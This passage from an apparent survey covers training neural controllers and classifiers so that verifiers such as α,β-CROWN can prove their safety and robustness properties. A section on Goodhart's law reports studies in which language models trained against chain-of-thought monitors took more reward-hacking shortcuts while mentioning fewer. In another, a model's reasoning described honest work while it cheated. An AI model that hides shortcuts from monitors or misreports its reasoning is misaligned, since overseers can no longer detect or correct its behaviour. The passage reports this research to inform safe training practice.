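5. When training ends, α,β-CROWN checks the finished networks and splits the remaining boxes further where necessary.

Training still includes a search for individual violations, but its weight, λ, is only 0.0001. The search is meant to remove most counterexamples quickly, so that the rest of training can go towards making the result provable. Boxes are split during training because bounds over the whole box would be far too loose to learn from, and a fine, uniform grid would waste most of its boxes on easy states. By the end of training, the quadrotor had 29 million boxes, 95.6 per cent of which passed without further splitting.

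### Moving the controller to where a certificate exists

In the system x(next) = 2x + u, joint training can adjust a network whose graph goes outside the lines −3x and −x until the graph lies between them, which makes x² a valid certificate.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that have random disturbances. Without training aimed at the proof, engineers retrain the controller and attempt the proof again, with no clear guidance on how the controller should change. The paper provides this guidance with a single loss that adds up how far the certified bounds violate the certificate's conditions. Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust both the certificate and the controller.

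In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) measured how much the certified region grows when the controller is trained along with the certificate. Their certificates limit the effect of disturbances on a pendulum. They started with a controller and a certificate from a classical method based on matrix inequalities, which certified a region with an area of 0.16. For the same controller and certificate, α,β-CROWN certified an area of 8.2. Training only the certificate raised this to 10.8, and training both the controller and the certificate raised it to 12.5.

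The better verifier therefore enlarged the region 51-fold, while changing the controller as well made it about 16 per cent larger than training the certificate alone did. In a second experiment, in which the motor's response was uncertain, the figures were 7.6-fold and 14 per cent. These experiments come close to comparing auditing with designing, which most work in control does not do. However, the starting controller came from a method that already supplied a certificate. A controller trained only for performance might need larger changes and gain more from them.

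Of the five effects, this one depends most on the control setting. Training can work out which way to adjust the controller only if there are equations for how a change in the action alters V at the next step. It also helps that the condition covers only one step, because interval bounds can loosen over longer sequences. Lin and colleagues show this with a system that rotates every state by 45 degrees at each step. A small square of starting states stays the same size as it turns, but interval bounds enclose the tilted square in an upright one about 1.4 times as wide, then tilt and enclose that larger square at the next step. After ten steps the bounds are 32 times too wide. Bounds on deep networks can loosen in the same way, because each layer acts like another step.

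### Leaving a margin

Because certified bounds are loose, a proof usually succeeds only if the condition holds with some margin. In the one-dimensional system, suppose a verifier must prove that x² falls at every state between 0.1 and 1, using interval bounds that treat 2x and u as separate quantities. The proof for the controller u = −1.5x, which halves the state at each step, must split this range into at least 11 pieces. The proof for u = −1.1x, which reduces the state by only a tenth at each step, needs at least 48, and the proof for u = −2x, which reaches the target in a single step, needs at least 6. All three controllers are stable, and x² is a valid Lyapunov function for each.

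Kong and colleagues prove more generally that if a certificate satisfies all its conditions strictly, and the bounds become exact as the pieces shrink, a sufficiently fine division will complete the proof. The theorem sets no limit on the number of pieces, so a large margin is still valuable.

Engineers can also ask for a margin when they train on points, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do by penalising every state at which V fails to fall by a chosen amount. Certified training adjusts the margin to each box, because the check on a box passes only when V falls by enough to cover the looseness of the bound there. Neither method depends on having equations of motion. For example, a classifier that scores the right label far above the others also leaves more room for loose bounds.

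### Making the bounds themselves tighter

Training can also tighten the bounds without changing the network's output. The formula (1 − d)·ReLU(x) + (1 + d)·ReLU(−x) + d·x equals |x| for every value of d. Setting d = 0 gives the sum network, and d = −1 gives the difference network. For d between −1 and 1, the upper interval bound over [−1, 1] is 2 + |d|. Training that lowers this bound moves d from −1 towards 0 while the output stays the same. In a real network the outputs would usually change, so the ordinary training objective has to keep them close to what the task requires.

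Lin and colleagues tighten interval bounds by training the weights in each layer toward the same sign. In one of their examples, two inputs each vary between −0.01 and 0.01. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the next takes five times the first result minus three times the second. The true output is −4x₁ − 4x₂, which stays within 0.08 of zero, but interval bounds only guarantee that it stays within 0.28. Lin and colleagues prove that the bounds are not loosened in this way when all the weights in each layer have the same sign, at least if the ReLUs between layers are ignored. Their training therefore penalises negative weights more heavily than positive ones.

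Counterexample-guided training gives no comparable incentive to make a proof easier to find. Before Junnarkar and colleagues trained anything, their search found no violation in a region of area 8.2, and α,β-CROWN could certify a region of the same area. After joint training on counterexamples, the region with no violation found had area 13.1 and the certifiable region had area 12.5, and verification took 26 minutes instead of 9. They attribute the gap between the two areas to looser bounds on the more flexible certificate. Some of the extra time may reflect the larger region.

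Minimising the bounds can reduce the number of pieces a proof needs, even when the controller stays fixed. Kong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trains the certificate on samples and verifies it afterwards. For a two-dimensional random process, the earlier method needed 92,911 pieces and theirs needed 607. For a pendulum with a finished controller, the number fell from 49,306 to 9,227, although their method took 423 seconds and the earlier one took 129. An auditor could also use this technique, because the certificate isn't part of the system under audit.

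Tightening the certified bounds requires only a differentiable verifier. *BernBRS* (2026) trains a controller by reinforcement learning and adds a penalty on the width of the controller's certified range of actions when its observations vary slightly. The penalty uses neither a Lyapunov function nor the equations of motion.

The bounds used in training can differ from those used in the final proof. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), developers of certified classifiers mostly train with interval bounds, which are loose but easy to optimise, and leave tighter bounds to the final branch-and-bound. This practice suggests that training with one verifier can also make a proof easier to find with another.

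### Building conditions in and handing over the pieces

When the form of V guarantees that it is positive, neither training nor the verifier has to deal with that condition. Adding a distance term is one way to guarantee it. Junnarkar and colleagues instead multiply a quadratic function by a factor that a network controls. In their first experiment, the network can vary this factor only between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can reshape the quadratic but can't make it negative.

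This technique also works outside control and needs no verifier. For example, capping any network's output at a maximum value guarantees that the output never exceeds it. But the technique can guarantee only properties that follow from the network's formula alone. Whether V falls at the next step also depends on the controller and the physics, so writing V in a convenient form cannot guarantee that it falls.

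The last effect concerns the verifier's work more than the network. When α,β-CROWN starts from the boxes that CT-BaB made during training, it still computes its own bounds for every box. A poor set of boxes can therefore waste time, but it can't lead the verifier to prove a false property.

Handing over boxes works well only with few input dimensions. For versions of the same random process, Kong and colleagues needed 607 pieces in two dimensions, 7,319 in three, 61,228 in four and 342,208 in five. The running time rose from 14 seconds to almost 32 hours. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

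*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that verifiers for larger networks can instead split the problem at a neuron whose input may be positive or negative, and treat the two cases separately. The number of cases then depends on the neurons that remain undecided rather than on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting neurons during training too, but the results would be harder to reuse, because the set of inputs that switch a neuron on changes as the network learns, whereas a box covers the same states whatever the weights are.

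## Training against a checker that can or cannot be fooled

Certified training adjusts a network until a checking program passes it. This is risky in much of machine learning because the trained network may pass the check but lack the property the check is meant to detect. The risk is much smaller in control because a sound verifier never passes a network that lacks the property, though it may reject one that has it.

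Shi and colleagues train on a bound ḡ that, whatever the weights are, is at least as large as the true violation g at every state in the box. If training lowers ḡ to zero, no violation remains in the box, regardless of how the weights changed. The gradient-based search yields only g*, the worst violation it found, and the true worst may be larger. Training can therefore lower g* to zero either by removing the violations or by making them harder to find.

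Networks can have well-hidden violations. For *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test of verifiers, researchers trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at a total of 206 chosen inputs and right answers at most others, so that standard attacks would not find the errors.

Counterexample-guided training uses the same kind of search, but its proofs still hold because a sound verifier checks the finished network, as in certified training. All the control proofs depend on this final check. If the training target is also sound, a violation that the search misses doesn't help the network pass.

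### A condition that covers almost nothing

A sound verifier proves exactly what is in the specification, but the specification may be easy to satisfy in a useless way. For example, states where V is above the threshold ρ pass automatically, so training can succeed by making V large almost everywhere.

Take the system x(next) = 2x + u, with starting states between −1 and 1. Suppose a poor controller applies u = −1.5x, with the size of u capped at 0.01, so it can bring the system to the target only from within 0.01 of it. With V = x² and ρ = 1, the condition fails at most states. With V = 25,000x², V is below 1 only within about 0.0063 of the target, where the controller halves the deviation at every step. A sound verifier can prove that the condition now holds throughout the box, but the proof guarantees convergence to the target from only 0.6 per cent of the box.

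Shi and colleagues prevent this with an extra term in the training loss. They fix ρ at 1 and draw random states from the box. If the share of these states with V below 1 is smaller than a chosen target, they add

λ × the average of max(0, V(x) − 1 + ε)

over the sampled states, where λ sets the weight of the term and ε is a small margin. Once the share reaches the target, the term disappears. In the example, with a target of one half, the average would be about 8,300, so training would push V down strongly. More states would then come under the Lyapunov condition, and the controller would have to learn to handle them. A higher target makes training harder, so an engineer has to decide how large a region is worth the trouble.

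This term relies on samples, so training could in principle fool it. That does little harm, because anyone can measure the region after training. Shi and colleagues do so by counting the grid points inside it.

Any specification of the form "if A, then B" is satisfied when A is never true. For example, a classifier that must be right whenever its confidence is high meets the requirement if its confidence is never high. A proof about one part of a system can be just as empty, for example if engineers install a provable program in a language model and the model does its work without using it. The remedy in both cases is to measure how much the proof covers and report that figure with the proof.

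### Exact arithmetic and the network that runs

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use between layers. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but the available numbers near it are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381. A proof that SoftSign never falls, though correct for the mathematical function, would therefore be false for the program.

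Such errors can build up over many layers. They also depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, so the same network can give different outputs under different optimisations. According to Manino and colleagues, the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

One response is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts. The programs ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

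Allowing for rounding in the bounds is more practical, and the verifier PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof also holds for the running program if V falls by a margin clearly larger than the accumulated rounding error, which is possible except very close to the target.

The organisers of the verification contest faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could rightly prove a property while another rightly refuted it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to respect the limits exactly. If the output breaks the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival that reported a proof.

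### Errors in the verifiers

A program that implements a sound algorithm may still contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 contest, which had 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues recorded errors for 8 of the 13 tools, counting both wrong verdicts and violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 errors, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108 and had no recorded errors.

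These figures may be too low, because a false "holds" usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain problems with known answers. One encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half with a violation and half without. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. The original *SoundnessBench* exposed real bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which many of the control proofs rely on.

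Training could make such a bug more dangerous. Shi and colleagues compute their training bounds with a software library that α,β-CROWN also uses. If an error in this library made the bounds too low for some unusual networks, training would tend to move towards those networks, and the final check could repeat the error. Checking the result with an unrelated verifier would reduce this risk. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

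A low error count doesn't show that a tool is safe to train against. SobolBox, another entrant, reports some properties as proved after an extensive search for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and its developer calls these verdicts unsound. SobolBox reported 204 proofs and had only two recorded errors of any kind. But the contest networks weren't trained to pass it, and training a network to do so could confine violations to inputs the search misses.

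### Goodhart's law and written reasoning

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. This is now generalised as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A school's exam results may reflect how much its pupils understand until the school starts to teach only what the exam contains. Pressure to raise a measure favours cases where it no longer tracks the goal. A certified bound avoids this problem for the stated property, because the true violation cannot exceed the bound for any choice of weights.

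Developers of language models mostly have to use checks that could be fooled. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The monitor works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26 per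 cent more common during the run. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts when the model was in fact taking more.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the monitor was still of some use.

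An OpenAI paper from 2025 likewise found that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on that paper, recommends training only on a model's final output and never on the reasoning that developers use to detect misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports several accidental breaches of this rule at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning).

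The pressure can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that used a common penalty to keep a model's output close to what it was before training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, possibly because the original model rarely wrote about cheating and any text that did so was penalized.

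These cases limit how far developers can apply the lessons of neural control. An engineer can feed every failed proof back into training without making later proofs less reliable. If a developer does the same with a monitor's alarms, training may stop the alarms without stopping the behaviour that triggered them. The lesson from control therefore supports training against a sound proof of the desired property, but not against just any available check.

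### A sound proof of a learned specification

Some checks combine a sound verifier with a partly learned specification. One benchmark in the 2026 contest concerns a network that generates road images with a car at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance of a car in an image, so the proposers attach a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate it. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small set.

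Such a proof is informative if the discriminator's estimate is reliable for the images this generator produces. But if engineers then train the generator on the verifier's bounds and keep the discriminator fixed, the generator could learn to produce images that show a car at 40 metres, or no car at all, but for which the discriminator estimates 20 metres. The verifier would correctly prove that the discriminator gives the desired estimate over the whole set. Goodhart's law would apply to the discriminator even though the verifier had not been fooled.

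An approximate specification can still be safe to train against if someone can bound its error. If the discriminator were never wrong by more than 1 metre, a proof that its estimate stays within 2 metres of the request would show that the car is within 3 metres of the request. The bound would have to hold for every image that training could lead the generator to produce, and good average accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't establish that.

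It also matters which parts training can change. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that a classifier labels them all correctly. If engineers train only the classifier, training can't make the test easier by changing the images, though the classifier may still fail on real slanted handwriting that the generative network doesn't reproduce. If they train both networks together, the generative network could learn to slant the digits less and less, until the proof covers almost no slant. This is another form of the collapse of the certified region, and engineers can prevent it by keeping the generative network fixed or by requiring a minimum slant. Safety specifications for open-ended models are hard to write down, so engineers may be strongly tempted to let a learned judge supply them, and a proof would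 then inherit the judge's errors.

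## Networks outside control trained for proof, and what it costs

An image classifier has no equations of motion and no target state, so nobody can write a Lyapunov function for it. If training for proof also works on classifiers, the special advantages of control can't fully explain its success.

### Certified training for image classifiers

Researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to an image alters the label the network gives it. The limit on how far each pixel may change is called ε. For example, ε = 2/255 means that every pixel can change by up to two levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the label.

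The basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), trains a network using interval bounds on each label's score. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the score for "cat" lies between 2.0 and 3.1 and the score for "dog" between 0.5 and 2.2. These bounds don't rule out "dog" scoring higher. IBP training calculates the error as if "cat" had scored 2.0 and "dog" 2.2, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once the upper bound for "dog" is below the lower bound for "cat", the bounds prove that "cat" scores higher.

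IBP alone produces networks that are easy to verify but not very accurate. Its successors therefore mix interval bounds with adversarial training, in which a search program attacks each image and the network learns from the altered version. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × (error on the attacked image) + α × (error from the interval bounds).

Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only over a smaller box around the attacked image. Neither method trains on a sound bound on the worst case, so the guarantee comes entirely from a verifier checking the finished network.

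*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which adds a teacher to this mixture. The teacher is a network that has had only adversarial training. A new network, the student, learns to give the same label probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while the interval term keeps the student provable. Each pair of figures in the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

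| Images | ε | IBP alone | AD-CERT | Teacher, ordinary accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.9 / 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 88.7 |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 73.6 |
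| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 46.8 |

Some other networks do better on particular tasks. One participant in the 2026 verification contest trained classifiers with MTL-IBP, and Ladner and colleagues list a network with 83.5 per cent ordinary and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast the output can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent. The hardest test in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At 1/255, the paper's method reaches 28.6 per cent ordinary and 14.1 per cent certified accuracy.

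### One architecture, different training

In control, researchers have rarely compared a network trained only for performance with one trained for proof. Comparing the teachers with the students comes close, because they share a seven-layer architecture but differ in their training. The teachers are trained for robustness as well as accuracy, but not for proof.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher kept the correct label under a strong set of attacks for 72.4 per cent of test images and the student for 68.4 per cent, so the teacher appears more robust, judging by these attacks. But when Melis and colleagues gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image, it could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images, while it proved the student robust on 65.1 per cent of the whole test set.

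Ten images are a small sample, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a similar comparison on 500, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier proved 1.2 per cent of the images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent for the student. At 8/255, the figures were 0 and 35.8 per cent. On TinyImageNet the difference was smaller, at 17.4 and 32.6 per cent, so an auditor working on that teacher would have proved about half as many images as the designer could with the student.

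This is stronger evidence for the effect of training than anything in the control experiments. The attacks failed on most images, so violations that a good attack would find can't explain most of the teacher's failed proofs. The evidence also comes from a field without a Lyapunov function or a physical model, which supports the argument's second premise.

One benchmark in the 2026 contest isolates the effect of training in the same way. The team behind the verifier CORA took a single architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, and trained it on each of three image sets by three methods: ordinary training, IBP and set-based training. The resulting nine networks are used in 180 problems, with a time limit averaging 30 seconds per problem to encourage fast verification. The contest ranks verifiers, so its scores don't show how much each training method helped, but sorting the organisers'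 published result files for every tool by training method would show it.

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report a contrary result in *Veriphi*. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.006, their verifier proved 67 per cent of images for an adversarially trained network and 1 per cent for one trained with IBP. They conclude that certified training fails on complex images. However, they trained the adversarial network against changes of up to 8/255 and the IBP network against only up to 2/255, so the networks differed in training strength as well as method.

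Their figures for digits are also hard to believe. The share of images proved for the IBP network rises from 18 per cent at ε = 0.01 to 78 per cent at ε = 0.08, even though any proof for a larger change also covers the smaller ones. Chance variation between random samples of 512 images can't explain such a rise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the much larger body of results in which certified training works on CIFAR-10.

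### Stable neurons, sets and logic gates

A ReLU neuron is stable over a set of inputs if the number it receives is always positive or always negative for inputs in that set. The verifier then has to consider only one case for that neuron instead of two. With 20 unstable neurons, there can be about a million combinations of cases. Xiao and colleagues developed an early training method to reduce this number, which, as Lin and colleagues recount, adds a term to the loss that favors stability under every permitted change to an input.

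A tool called ReluSplitter does the reverse. It takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network in which stable neurons have become unstable, which makes the property harder to prove. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU that receives z is stable. Rewriting z as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same value but uses two unstable neurons. For the 2026 contest, ReluSplitter's developers applied it to older benchmarks and allowed three times as long for the altered problems.

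When Lin and colleagues trained small networks to recognise digits, a heavier same-sign penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could settle within a minute to as much as 90 per cent. This share includes images for which the verifier found a counterexample, so a fragile network could score well on it. Lin and colleagues therefore tested robustness separately, and found that adding the penalty to ordinary training improved it. Adding the penalty to IBP training somewhat reduced both accuracy and robustness. With too heavy a penalty, the losses outweighed the gains in every case.

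Set-based training replaces intervals with zonotopes, sets whose description records how each quantity depends on the original inputs, so the terms in an expression such as 2x − x partly cancel. CORA trains networks by passing many zonotopes through them at once on a graphics processor, to try to make the networks more robust and easier to verify.

Engineers can also build a network from logic gates. Each unit takes two bits and applies an operation learned in training, such as AND or XOR, so the finished network is a digital circuit. To check whether any permitted input changes the label it outputs, an engineer can translate the circuit into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The proof involves no rounding because the circuit uses no fractional numbers. However, it can still take exponentially long in the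 worst case, and engineers must first convert the inputs to bits.

Networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1 go part of the way towards this. The 2026 contest includes three that recognise German traffic signs. Two also have some ordinary weights and reach 95.3 and 96.5 per cent accuracy. The third has only binary weights and reaches 81.5 per cent, but its input images are also smaller, so the binary weights may explain only part of the difference.

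### A docking controller designed for k-induction

A controller can be designed for proof without a Lyapunov function. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues study a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. Their proof uses k-induction. Ordinary induction shows that each step of a system preserves a property, whereas k-induction considers k steps together, starting from an arbitrary state. It can therefore prove that something improves over several steps even if it sometimes gets worse over one.

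Mandal and colleagues require that after k steps either the spacecraft's distance to the target or its speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. They accept a fall in speed because a spacecraft that is drifting away needs time to turn round. Speed can't keep falling for ever, so the spacecraft must eventually start to approach. They measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which is easier for the verifier than the straight-line distance.

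They began with a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which others had designed without this proof in mind. Verification was slow, and in many regions it found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. The controller didn't have the property, so a faster verifier would not have helped.

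So they changed the design. They reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons and replaced the smooth activation function with ReLU. They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the controller's inputs, and they rewarded it for reducing the measure of distance used in the proof. They also shortened the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5. The new controller flew almost straight to the target from the state where the old one had wandered off.

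They had divided the states into 71 regions, and the verifier then proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. It took a little over three minutes per region on average, and 72 minutes for the slowest.

Because Mandal and colleagues made all these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered most. They also prove only that the spacecraft will at some point move towards the target. Proving that it arrives would also require showing that it keeps getting closer, which they leave to future work. They report more complete guarantees for the same docking problem from a controller trained jointly with a certificate similar to a Lyapunov function.

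### What the proofs cost

On digits, AD-CERT's networks lose 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy compared with their teachers. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. A smaller loss may be possible at 2/255, since the contest's MTL-IBP network is about 5 points less accurate than AD-CERT's teacher. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too, so the total loss compared with ordinary training is larger than these figures.

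Training for proof also sacrifices some resistance to known attacks. The CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 withstood the attacks on 4 per cent fewer of the test images than its teacher did. In return, much less is left in doubt. The student withstood the attacks without a proof on only 3.3 per cent of the test images. The teacher withstood them on 72.4 per cent, nearly all without a proof, and a stronger attack might still succeed on some of these. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how determined the attackers are and how serious an error would be.

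Training also takes longer. Deshmukh and colleagues found that IBP doubled the training time of their networks. For every batch of images, AD-CERT needs the interval calculation, a search for attacks and a pass through the teacher, which has to be trained first.

Even networks trained for proof can take a long time to verify. The participant who supplied the MTL-IBP networks to the contest ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no verdict in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. These cases alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

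The limits of verifiers also affect which network looks best. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider version of the network had higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one (85.4 against 83.5 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 against 66.0 per cent). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. If all these images were provable, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6. So part of the accuracy that developers give up for proof may reflect the limits of today's verifiers.

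### What easily proved networks can represent

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves the main result on what networks with tight interval bounds can represent. For every continuous real-valued function on a closed and bounded set, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as we like, and the interval bounds on its output are also as close as we like to the true range. This is encouraging, because better training would not close the accuracy gap if easily verified networks could represent only a few simple functions. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it.

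Interval bounds can be close without being exact. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no ReLU network can "completely provably classify" certain sets of just three points on a line. However the network classifies the points, interval bounds cannot prove some true claim about its robustness around them. This is compatible with the earlier theorem. For any margin of error we choose in advance, some network has bounds that are close enough, but that network, like every other, will have true claims that hold by too small a margin for its own bounds to prove.

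The second theorem in the 2021 paper is about networks with a single hidden layer. These networks can approximate any continuous function, but for some simple sets of points, interval bounds cannot prove any of them correct, even if we require proofs of only some of the true claims. Depth therefore matters more for provable networks than for ordinary ones.

Better bounds help only up to a point. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* compares the common methods that bound each neuron separately by a convex region, such as the area between two straight lines. For functions of one variable, the more advanced methods give exact bounds for a larger class of functions than intervals do. They can also give exact bounds for exponentially more of the networks that represent the same function. For functions of several variables, even the most precise method of this kind cannot give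 exact bounds for networks that represent the general class of convex, monotone, piecewise-linear functions.

All these negative results are about bounds computed in a single pass over the whole set of inputs. A complete verifier can still find the proof by splitting the problem at unstable neurons, though this may take time exponential in the number of neurons. Splitting works because a ReLU network is a linear function once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, and its exact range is then easy to compute. The negative results matter more for training, because methods that rely on interval bounds favour networks for which such bounds work well.

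### Whether networks become provable by becoming simpler

A sceptic could argue that training for proof succeeds by making networks do less. The docking controller lost more than nine tenths of its hidden neurons, and classifiers lose accuracy. Experiments with the weight α, which controls the influence of the interval bounds, also support the objection. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they reduced α, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

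But the initial rise shows that a strong interval term was making the networks simpler than a proof required. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary accuracy has also risen from 67.5 per cent with IBP alone to 83.5 per cent with the contest's MTL-IBP network, while certified accuracy has risen from 56.0 to 66.0 per cent. If networks became provable only by doing less, the gains in ordinary accuracy should have lowered certified accuracy. ReluSplitter's equivalent networks also show that a proof can become harder or easier while the network computes exactly the same function.

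In control, when Shi and colleagues trained the planar quadrotor's controller on certified bounds, its certified region grew and verification became much faster, with the same architecture and verifier. Better verifiers can also save time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes an update to α,β-CROWN that can cut the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

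This reply shows that the proofs needed less computation without covering less. It doesn't show that the controllers stayed equally complex, because a controller that works from more starting states may follow a simpler rule. The redesigned docking controller flies more directly than its larger predecessor, which isn't a drawback, because simplicity is a problem only when the task needs the complexity that training removed.

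How often that happens depends on how many good solutions a task has. Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that when there are many, developers can choose one with other desirable properties, such as being certifiable, without losing performance. In digit recognition, provable networks lose well under one percentage point of accuracy. For colour photographs, nobody has yet found a provable network as accurate as the best unprovable ones. Under the theorem on interval approximation, one may exist, perhaps at a much larger size, but current training methods don't find it.

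## Language models: parts rebuilt so that they can be proved

Most networks trained so that their properties can be proved are built from simple layers and ReLUs. Language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, is much harder to bound.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that processes each token's list separately. Each attention head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. Finally, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

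Attention turns scores into weights using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A change in one score therefore changes every weight. As Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) explain in *Vertex-Softmax*, verifiers have to replace softmax with a looser approximation. Attention also multiplies uncertain quantities, both when it compares two tokens and when it applies the weights. Most transformers also have layer normalisation, which divides each token's list of numbers by the list's standard deviation.

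A better verifier helps a little. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found an exact bound for a weighted softmax sum when the verifier has only an interval for each score. With K scores there are 2ᴷ combinations of interval endpoints, but the worst case is always one of K + 1 of them. They tested the bound on small attention networks that read handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03. The share of correctly labelled images that the verifier could certify rose from 20 to 78 per cent for networks that only distinguish 0 from 1, and from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent for networks that recognise all ten digits.

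### Proving the accuracy of finished transformers

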